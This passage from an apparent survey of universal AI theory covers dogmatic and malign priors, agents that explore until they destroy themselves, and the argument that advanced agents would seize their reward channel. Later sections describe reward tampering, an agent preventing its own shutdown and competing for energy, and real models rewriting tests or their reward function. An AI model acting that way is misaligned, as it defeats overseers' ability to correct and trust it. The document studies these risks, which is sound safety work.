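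Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep" and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An agent that does not know what comes next could as reasonably assume an average outcome as the worst one. Until someone finds a principled reason to choose between these assumptions, the theory does not settle whether a universal agent with negative rewards would seek its own death. Designers who care about the answer would have to model shutdown explicitly and decide what value the agent should give it.

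## How the choice of prior can ruin a universal agent

The universal prior depends on which universal machine is used to measure program length. This choice does little harm to Solomonoff induction, because it changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for some choices of machine, AIXI behaves disastrously no matter how much experience it gets.

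The difference arises because AIXI acts. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it soon gets evidence against a bad hypothesis. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict those well, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

### A prior that forbids experiments

Suppose that an agent can do nothing, which pays 0.3 in every cycle, or do something else. Its prior contains two worlds.

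| | Harsh world (probability 0.9) | Generous world (probability 0.1) | Expected reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Do anything else, even once | 0 for ever | 1 for ever | 0.1 |

The agent does nothing, since 0.3 is more than 0.1. Both worlds give a reward of 0.3 for doing nothing, so receiving it leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 under Bayes' rule. The agent therefore makes the same choice in every cycle. If it lives in the generous world, it forgoes 0.7 each time and never finds out. It would act only if it gave the generous world a probability above 0.3, or if the reward for doing nothing were below 0.1.

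Leike and Hutter show how to do this with any computable policy π. They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted average of all environments that AIXI uses for its predictions. They then construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays 0 for ever once the agent deviates. For any small number ε, they combine the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

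The resulting mixture is still universal, because ξ gives every environment some weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens, so ν remains 1/ε times as probable as ξ. Deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as it expects to earn more than ε by doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the agent follows an arbitrary policy like a dogma to avoid the punishment it expects for deviating. If the agent has a finite lifetime, for every policy there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy to the end.

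One example is a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI is vulnerable because it plans ahead. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the problem, since threats about later cycles don't affect its choices.

The machine behind a dogmatic prior need not be very unusual. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run any program written for the ordinary machine if the program is lengthened by −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translator has to contain a description of π, which is short if π is as simple as "do nothing". Allowing only machines with short translators would therefore probably not exclude dogmatic priors. Seven extra bits lead a predictor to make a few more errors at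 worst, but they can permanently determine an agent's behaviour.

Other bad priors are more contrived. Under the "indifference prior", the machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits so that all actions look equally good, but this requires every program to be longer than the number of cycles in the agent's life. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that limits program length and running time, from taking any action.

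### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg–Hutter intelligence also weights environments by a universal prior, so it has the same weakness. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, which is that of an agent that tries to minimise its reward. AIXI can also score badly with its prior unchanged if the measure puts almost all its weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. For every computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine for which the measure gives that policy close to the highest possible score.

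Pareto optimality does not set AIXI apart from other policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival policy ever acts differently from the original, some computable environment reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot refute the original's Pareto optimality, which would require doing at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

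These theorems prove that bad machines exist, but they do not show that a sensible designer would pick one. A definition of a "natural" machine might exclude all the bad ones, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking does not converge. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. Everyone would then use the same machine, but Özkural's argument concerns prediction, and a machine that works well for prediction may still make an agent dogmatic.

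Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors can trap Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, as long as nothing restricts how the prior spreads its weight over environments that react to the agent. The notable exception they name is an agent that observes the full state of its environment, can recover from every mistake and looks further ahead over time, which will eventually act optimally.

### Agents that try everything

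One possible remedy is to make the agent experiment more than its own expected reward would justify. Several agents that do this are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment their performance approaches the best still possible from the situation they have reached. One of them uses Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again.

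This agent would not stay idle in the example above. Each draw has a 10% chance of selecting the generous world, so the agent has about a 90% chance of acting within 22 draws. But if the prior was right about the odds, nine out of ten agents that act then receive 0 for ever. They still count as asymptotically optimal, because they can no longer do any better.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for any given event, every asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose its recurring opportunities to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since any capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, has the means to destroy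 itself.

The proof rests on a lemma called "Try Everything". Even if the agent has tried a course of action a thousand times in a recurring situation without success, there is a computable environment that matches everything seen so far and in which the next attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never made this attempt would do badly in that environment, and asymptotic optimality requires it to do well in every computable environment. So it must try again, and the same argument applies after every further failure. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further attempts.

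The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward for ever, because an agent that knew it had found such an environment could stop exploring. This assumption is mild, and the result holds without it for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. More importantly, the theorem covers only agents that rule out no computable environment in advance. It also gives no time limit, so an engineer cannot use it to predict whether a given system will come to harm in a week or in a billion years.

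Even so, the theorem undermines the textbook assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about dangerous environments, because methods that rely on it ignore the failures that matter most. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right never to test the idea, even though that meant he never found out. An agent that must eventually be optimal everywhere cannot leave such ideas untested, so this kind of optimality is a poor goal for a safe agent.

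AIXI itself can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 forever. The agent initially gives "forever" a probability of one half, and each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Testing the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test in cycle 100, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another test would lower the expected value to about 0.455 at best, so the agent never tries the action again.

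Cohen and colleagues rightly find this reasonable. But the do-nothing agent follows the same reasoning, since both agents trust their prior about actions they have not tried. They differ only in that the do-nothing agent's prior is not sensible. Building a cautious universal agent therefore requires either a trustworthy prior or another source of information about danger, such as a human mentor who does the exploring, as Cohen and colleagues propose.

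### Reasoners inside short programs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" even if no adversary picks the machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that runs an entire universe from simple laws may be shorter than one that describes a single room. For Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough to specify the rule, a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life, and an instruction that selects one cell as the program's output. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

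Intelligent beings in such a universe could work out that their world is one of the short programs in the universal prior. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could take control of the output cell and use it to display accurate predictions of events in our universe. Their program would then fit the data and keep its weight. At some important moment they could switch to a false prediction, chosen to make anyone relying on the universal prior act as they wished.

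For this to work, their program must compete with programs that predict the data by describing our universe and then locating the sensor that produces the data, which may take many bits. The beings must also locate the sensor, but they need to consider only places where somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision. They can also favour users whose reference machine gives the beings' universe a short description. Xu guesses that this selection could multiply their program's weight by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits, though nobody has a way to check these figures.

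One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu answers that the code contains only simple laws of nature, and that the decision to cheat comes from beings who evolved under those laws. Another objection is that civilisations with different aims would cancel one another out. But a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest such universe might dominate, and civilisations with different aims may care about different decisions.

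A later post, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, questions whether the beings could meet a more basic requirement, which is to understand the universal prior well enough to steer it with much less computing power than it takes to use the prior. One reply is that such gaps in computing power are common, because algorithms of very different efficiency often solve the same problem.

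Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought Solomonoff induction reasons correctly. If it concluded that we might live in a simulation, he thought, we should take that possibility seriously too, and there would be no manipulation. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly withdraws this objection. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior allows the data to come from anywhere, even the inside of a star, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors, which the users know from the start. A hypothesis about beings who single out decision makers already contains part of this information, so it needs fewer extra bits and gains an undeserved advantage.

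Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing universes they will never visit. Their hypothesis also loses probability whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice and is unsure whether the question matters outside theory.

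The error bounds for Solomonoff induction do not rule out manipulation, because they limit the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a manipulative program is 10 bits shorter than the best honest one and both have predicted perfectly so far. The predictor then gives the manipulative program 1,024 times as much weight. When that program finally makes its false prediction, the predictor assigns the true outcome a probability of less than one in a thousand. The resulting loss is only about 10 bits, which the bound allows. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests excluding programs that run for too long, which preserves the bound. Another points out that a program with goals of its own could still wait for the right moment. The argument remains a chain of plausible guesses, but it identifies a real gap in the guarantee, since a predictor with an excellent average record can still fail when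 accuracy matters most.

### Favouring programs that are short given what one knows

All these difficulties come from the starting weights, but "No Free Lunch" theorems rule out doing without any bias. Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland illustrate this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* with a toy model of evolution. Every creature in an infinite population answers questions numbered 0 to 18 with a number from 0 to 18, and all possible sets of answers are equally common. Each day brings one question, and only the creatures that answer it correctly survive. After three different questions, every survivor has a perfect record, yet only 1 in 19 will answer a new question correctly on the fourth day, the same proportion as by chance.

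Experience cannot supply the missing bias either. The past success of simple theories does not settle which kinds of problem will come next, because predicting that is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues draw a consequence for AI safety. If E is any condition that held throughout training, then training examples of safe behaviour fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe while E holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well, so only a bias can favour the first rule.

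Ebtekar and colleagues therefore look for a defensible bias. They concede that simplicity depends on the language, and that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. They propose to favour programs that are accessible, meaning short for someone who can use all the information they already have, rather than simple in an absolute sense. They call this information the vantage point, q. For an AI system, q might contain its own code, its stored files and a snapshot of the web. For example, *Hamlet* is long, but anyone who has a copy can refer to it in a few words.

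Their predictor M^q works like Solomonoff induction, except that its programs may consult q. They measure a predictor's loss L on data x as the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to x, in bits. For any rival predictor μ_p with program code p, they prove that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c$$

The left side is the regret of M^q against the rival. On the right, M^{p,q} is the same universal predictor with the rival's code added to its library, so the logarithm measures how much that code would help it predict x. This is the information the code holds about x beyond what is already in q. The constant c depends only on the reference machine.

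In the proof, the left side equals log₂(μ_p(x)/M^q(x)) by the definition of loss. A universal predictor that can read p includes "run p" among its hypotheses with a fixed weight, so M^{p,q}(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). Replacing μ_p(x) with M^{p,q}(x) gives the right side, and the fixed fraction becomes part of c.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and the rival's code contains the first 100 results. The rival loses about 900 bits and M^q about 1,000, and the difference of 100 is the information the rival had in advance. If its code instead contained 100 random bits unrelated to the tosses, it would have no advantage. An older bound increased with the length of the rival's code regardless of its contents, so it was the same in both cases. In a second theorem, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected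 to generate code with much information about the data. Designers therefore need additional information, not just ingenuity, to produce a much better predictor, and if they have that information they can add it to q.

The vantage point also makes the choice of machine less important for prediction. Anyone who prefers another language can put an interpreter for it into q, and programs can then call that interpreter with a short pointer. A reference machine is still needed, and c depends on it, but Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on one that keeps such constants small.

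The guarantee is that no realistic alternative will do much better than M^q, though M^q may still predict badly. It also applies only to this measure of loss. If we count right and wrong guesses instead, there is a sequence on which M^q guesses wrong every time, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues do not regard this sequence as natural, since its construction depends on M^q itself, and they leave the general case to future work.

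The theorem guarantees much less for agents than for predictors. It compares predictors on the same data, but an agent's actions determine which data it gets. The do-nothing agent correctly predicts its reward of 0.3 in every cycle, even if it could get a reward of 1 by acting. A difference of a few bits, which is absorbed into the constant c, can make an agent dogmatic. Access to more information could help if q contained reliable evidence about the actions the agent avoids, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does.

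### The philosophers' objections

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) questions whether Solomonoff's approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor or a theoretical ideal for machine learning. He stresses that there is no truly universal prior and no universal learning method, "Bayesian or otherwise". Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this, and likewise ask others who appeal to simplicity what it is relative to, and why. Their own answer does not require claiming that the world is simple. It gives a good reason to prefer M^q to other predictors that people could use, but no reason to believe that the predictions of M^q are true, so Occam's razor still lacks a justification in that sense.

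Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two defences of the theory conflict. Defenders respond to the objection that the prior depends on the machine by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. They respond to the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that people can use computable approximations. According to Neth, these approximations do not have the universal convergence that the first defence relies on.

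The vantage point eases the complaint about the machine, but the rest of the dilemma remains because M^q is also incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that for every computable predictor there is another, about equally fast, that confidently predicts the opposite and can outperform it without limit on some data. An approximation can still compete with every predictor that is both short and fast, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the length of that predictor's code. The theorem is therefore a standard of comparison for systems that people can build, and experiments must determine how close trained networks come to it.

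## The argument that advanced agents would take control of their reward

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a ready-made way to forge rewards, the delusion box, and assumed that the agents had explored enough to believe it existed. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover for itself, from experience, that it can interfere with the process that delivers its reward, and would then try to control that process permanently. In a summary for the technology site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with the survival of humanity. The argument needs six assumptions, and most of the dispute concerns the one about the agent's initial beliefs about where its reward comes from.

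### A box and a camera

The example avoids the difficulty of judging how good the world is by assuming that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures it. The designers want an agent to raise this number. Because the agent is a program on a computer, they point a camera at the box, software reads the digits in the image, and the computer passes the result to the agent as its reward.

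Designers can give a chess program the rules of chess, but nobody can write down the rules of the real world, so an agent acting there must learn how its actions affect its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen names two hypotheses it could form. The reward equals the number on the box under the distal model, and the number the camera records under the proximal model. Both models fit everything the agent has seen, because the two numbers have always matched. An agent that believes the distal model will improve the world, since the box measures how good the world is, but one that believes the proximal model can get as much reward by controlling what the camera records.

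An experiment can distinguish the distal model from the proximal model. While the box shows 0.6, the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The camera reads a 1, so the agent receives 1, and the distal model is wrong. The reward physically arrives through the camera, so the experiment could not have ended differently. Whenever the agent makes the measurement differ from the thing measured, its reward will follow the measurement. More generally, Cohen and colleagues say that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to.

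Designers might try to teach the agent that the paper does not count by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that marks the resulting rewards as invalid. But the proximal model then needs only a small change, that the reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Cohen told Hear This Idea that enough such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and that he would like people to investigate this.

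In real systems, a reward function takes the place of the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this function is in practice a computer program, and that an agent may have an incentive to change its code or its output. If people train the program with their feedback, the agent may also gain by influencing that feedback. The same kind of interference is possible in animals. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner raised a rat's "reward" directly with an electrode in the pleasure centre of its brain.

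### When the experiment is worth its cost

A rational agent runs the experiment only if it expects to gain from it. Suppose that honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per cycle, that controlling the camera would yield 1, and that running the experiment forfeits one cycle's entire reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, it expects to gain 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each remaining cycle, so the experiment is worthwhile if more than 150 cycles remain. If the proximal model takes 30 more bits to describe, the universal prior makes it about a billion times less likely than the distal one, and the agent would need more than 1.6 billion cycles. An agent that values each cycle only 0.9 times as much as the one before will not experiment in either case, because all its future cycles together are worth only ten present ones.

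The first four assumptions Cohen lists in the interview imply that the agent would run the experiment. The other two concern what it can do with the result.

| No. | Assumption | Step it supports | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would | It thinks of both models | A system for a narrow task may perform well without any such hypotheses |
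| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It wants to know which model is right | Designers may build an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions |
| 3 | It does not start out far more confident in the distal model | It takes the proximal model seriously | The proximal model may be much more complicated, as in chess |
| 4 | Experiments are cheap | It runs the test | The agent may care only about the near future, or have few actions to choose from |
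| 5 | Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | It can exploit the result | Its actions may have no effect outside a sealed room |
| 6 | A much more advanced agent usually beats a less advanced one if it is possible to win | People cannot stop it | The agent may not be far enough ahead of people |

Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent must work out what earns points in each game within the first few attempts, which means forming and testing hypotheses. Much valuable real-world work requires the same ability, though a system that does one fixed job may never need it.

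The third assumption depends most on the setting. A chess program can explain its rewards with the hypothesis that winning brings reward. The proximal alternative is that it is on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and gives reward when it registers a win. This hypothesis is far more complicated, and the program could hardly test it through chess moves. But an agent that works with computers, cameras and people needs a detailed model of them anyway, so the proximal model requires few extra bits.

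Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had already designed an agent to which this conclusion does not apply. It shares a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about the reward it gets before the operator opens the door, so nothing it causes outside can happen soon enough to raise that reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. They also prove that, if its prior penalises memory use heavily enough, it will very probably settle on a model of the world that gives it no reason to seek power outside the room. This second proof assumes that accurate models that do give it such a reason need more memory than the true model. The agent may still deceive the operator with convincing wrong answers, which they think people could safely correct by trial and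 error.

A short horizon is less reliable without the sealed room. Cohen points out that an agent maximising its reward over the next hour may find a way to stop the clock that ends the hour. The designers then have to ask how long the agent would need to stop the clock, which could be much less time than it would need to seize power.

### From the camera to the world

Putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera is harmless in itself, but people would soon notice and switch the agent off, so an agent with a long horizon has a reason to prevent interference before it tampers openly. Overwriting the memory cell that stores its reward would not be enough, because people could still shut down the computer. Cohen and Hutter add that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Raising the probability of permanent maximum reward from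 99.9999% to 99.99999% is still an improvement, so the agent would compete with humanity for all available energy.

The claim about energy is weaker than the claim that the agent would seize control, because it requires each further precaution to remove more risk than it creates. Cohen himself says that once an agent is almost certain of its reward, untried actions such as taking its own computer apart become less attractive, and some large engineering projects might be unattractive for the same reason. People could still fare very badly while the agent was securing its position.

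Cohen does not expect other AI systems to protect against such an agent. If the systems guarding against it would also seize their own rewards given the chance, a more advanced agent could offer them maximum reward for ever in exchange for staying out of its way, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument applies only if the guards satisfy the same assumptions as the agent. For example, a guard that cares only about the next hour would gain little from the offer.

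### How much is proved

If all evidence about the reward arrives through the reward channel, no observation can refute the proximal model. The rest of the 2022 paper is an argument from premises that its three authors consider plausible. They give no measured threshold for how advanced an agent must be for any of the six assumptions, and no probability that all six will hold together.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer theorems about a related danger. In their model, a designer's true preferences r* are too complex to write down, so a highly capable agent maximises an approximation r̂, which judges outcomes and not the actions that led to them. They prove a lower bound on the information that r̂ must contain about r* to avoid catastrophe:

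$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

Here V† is the value below which the result counts as catastrophic. V̄ is the average true value when the agent maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences, and σ̄ is the spread around that average. The divergence d_KL measures how different two biased coins are, one with each of these probabilities of landing heads. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach, if it tried, is p. A small p raises the bound because the designer must then identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unreachable.

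If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits of information, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But with V† at 0.5, the divergence reaches a terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, and nobody has measured such quantities for a real system. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share a value, but still assumes that the value of one group gives no information about the value of another.

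These theorems do not prove the 2022 argument, because the failures have different causes. The agent in the theorems fails because its objective misstates what people want. In the box example, the measure is perfect, but the agent fails because it receives the measure through a camera. A better description of human preferences would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Shaped by reward without pursuing it

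Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thinks reward plays a different role in real systems. His 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* deals with "policy gradient" methods, a common family of training algorithms. After the system acts and receives a reward, the algorithm adjusts the network to act that way more often in similar situations. The network may never represent the reward. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid any suggestion of pleasure.

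Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing images of trash and bins when the button is pressed, so the training strengthens its tendencies to recognise and pick up trash. Later the robot learns about the button and considers pressing it. Pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leaves the trash lying around. A robot that has come to care about tidying therefore has a reason not to press the button, just as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues declines to rewrite its goal.

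Turner argues that training need not produce reward-seekers, even though it selects for systems that get a lot of reward, because it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and this is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, seeking the object and seeking red things to the same degree. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people care mainly about other things. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method whose systems approach AIXI.

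Cohen answered this objection in the interview. He thinks it is partly a difference of language, since "the program wants to win at chess" and "the program believes that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same behaviour. In his terms, the third assumption fails for Turner's robot because training has given it an enormous bias towards the distal model. He prefers his own wording because it makes that bias explicit and leads designers to ask whether a given system has it.

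His other reply concerns agents that must learn what a task requires while they carry it out. Such an agent has to treat some observation as evidence of success, perhaps a score on a screen or a user who says "perfect, that's great". The agent can interfere with the physical source of that observation, whether or not we call the observation reward. Cohen considers evolution a slow optimiser that can test a trait only by waiting for real offspring. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also try out behaviour in imagined situations. Evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm could account for such a change before it happened.

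These replies are strongest for agents that keep learning their goals after deployment, and weaker for a system that learned in training what its users usually want and then follows instructions. Even an agent that watches a score may use it as people use a thermometer, to learn about something else it cares about. Whether it does depends again on its initial bias, which neither Turner nor Cohen has measured.

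In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner withdraws one of his original arguments. He had thought that training could hardly reinforce reward-seeking early on, because a new system would not yet have a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have internal representations of reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

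### Whether AIXI can represent the wrong goal

A theory in which the agent pursues reward by definition may miss an important danger called inner misalignment, in which training produces a system that pursues something other than its reward. For example, a system trained on a game where the star is always at the right-hand edge might learn to go right instead of to find the star. A reader of Cole Wyeth's 2026 post *The AIXI Perspective on AI Safety* objected that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment" because it has, by definition, whatever goal the designer chooses.

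Wyeth replied that AIXI can show something similar. The process that generates rewards is part of AIXI's environment, so AIXI must learn how it works. A bad prior could make AIXI persistently believe a wildly wrong account of its rewards, and its behaviour might then look like that of a system with the wrong goal. Cohen commented under the same post that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, so the two are certainly compatible. However, he does not consider inner misalignment a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

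Wyeth accepts that AIXI's false beliefs are not quite the same as a trained network's wrong goal. He also asks whether trained systems will pursue reward. Today's models do not receive rewards while they work for users, but he expects developers to train them continually during long tasks, with many updates based on success. A competent system could then detect how well it was doing. He describes three ways it might still pursue something other than reward: its circumstances may change too much between training and deployment, it may reconsider its goals on reflection, or it may have learned a substitute goal that matches reward only until conditions change. Discussions with Cohen have made him less worried about the last two. He asks why a change of date that could flip a system's goal would not also ruin its abilities.

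This comparison between goals and abilities is doubtful. A system's plans will fail if it predicts the world badly, but it can pursue a changed goal just as competently as the original one. Rewards during deployment could correct the goal, but only if the system does not block the correction. Wyeth is unsure whether there is a problem here, but says this uncertainty does not justify proceeding as if there were none. He considers a system dangerous by default whether it pursues its reward or something else. Turner's objection therefore weakens the case for one particular disaster but does not show that trained systems are safe.

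### Reward as a message from people

The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement who objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem made the same complaint about the 2022 paper. The design of AIXI and similar learners doesn't require them to understand what a reward was meant to convey, so the commenter finds it unsurprising that they ignore the message. The commenter considers an assistance game a better model. In this game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine has to learn what they are.

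Cohen and colleagues had considered a version of this proposal. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine receives records of human behaviour instead of rewards and infers the goal behind that behaviour. Cohen explained in the interview that the same ambiguity returns. The machine may infer that people acted to bring about good results in the world, or that they acted so that human-like actions would appear in its records, since their actions reliably had both effects. A machine that adopts the second explanation has a reason to take control of the records. Cohen allows that a machine might find this explanation less plausible from the start than the corresponding one about rewards.

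The commenter finds this reply unconvincing. People know that everything they learn about others comes through their eyes and ears, and they still learn what others want. The paper ranks the machine's hypotheses by a loose analogy with AIXI, although AIXI is not a solution to the assistance game. It also assumes a learner of unlimited ability that receives only the crudest signals, when real people could explain themselves at length.

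The human example shows that a learner can understand its sense organs and still care about what lies beyond them, but it doesn't show how to build a machine with the same disposition. Wyeth's post identifies a related gap in the theory of assistance games, which usually treats the person and the machine as basic elements of the model. A real machine receives keystrokes from a terminal somewhere in the physical world. It has to work out which part of that world is the person whose preferences count, and the theory does not yet explain how it can do this.

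The commenter's claim about current practice is easier to test. Developers first train models on human text, then apply reinforcement learning in limited episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. The commenter argues that developers would adopt longer tasks or continual learning only if these methods also conveyed what they want. To change the commenter's mind, someone would have to describe a series of agents, each better than the last at learning what people want, until one suddenly ignores what people want, as AIXI does.

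### What reward hacking in real models shows

Language models often find ways to score well without doing what their developers intended. Turner distinguishes two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, for instance by writing the expected answers to software tests into its program. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Turner classed almost all the reward hacking that people had observed in the models of 2025 as specification gaming. In his experience, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the most corners of any deployed model.

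The line between the two is less clear when a model changes the tests, as some coding agents did according to 2026 reports that Marklund and colleagues cite. The tests correspond to the camera, so such an agent has interfered with the measurement. This makes it more credible that capable systems will find such opportunities when they lose little by experimenting. But the behaviour alone does not show whether the agent compared hypotheses about the source of its reward, as the 2022 argument requires, or repeated a trick that had worked in training. It also does not show that the agent would resist people who tried to repair the tests.

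Anthropic tested tampering more directly in a 2024 experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his view. The result is evidence that this model, in this setting, did not generally pursue its reward signal. It is weak evidence about today's much more capable agents. A low rate is also ambiguous when a system expects people to notice tampering, because even a system intent on reward would then have a reason not to tamper.

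A model's written reasoning is not conclusive either, Turner points out, because a model that writes about getting a higher reward may simply mean doing well, may be imitating texts about AI, or may want the reward as a means to something else. He has therefore specified a result that would prove his prediction wrong. A system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward and no demonstrations of doing so, would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task when it could have only one of them. It would have to do this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and by acting on the signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

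## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

AIXI cannot learn that it is a program running on a computer, because its definition places it outside the world it reasons about. It can still learn about other parts of that world, such as the camera that records its reward and the people who might switch it off. Its inability to learn about itself in this way is the most common criticism of the theory. A related problem is that none of AIXI's hypotheses fully describes a second agent like itself, because AIXI considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. Since 2015, researchers have found ways for universal agents to model one another and, more recently, themselves, but all of these agents still need unlimited computing power.

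### The view from outside the game

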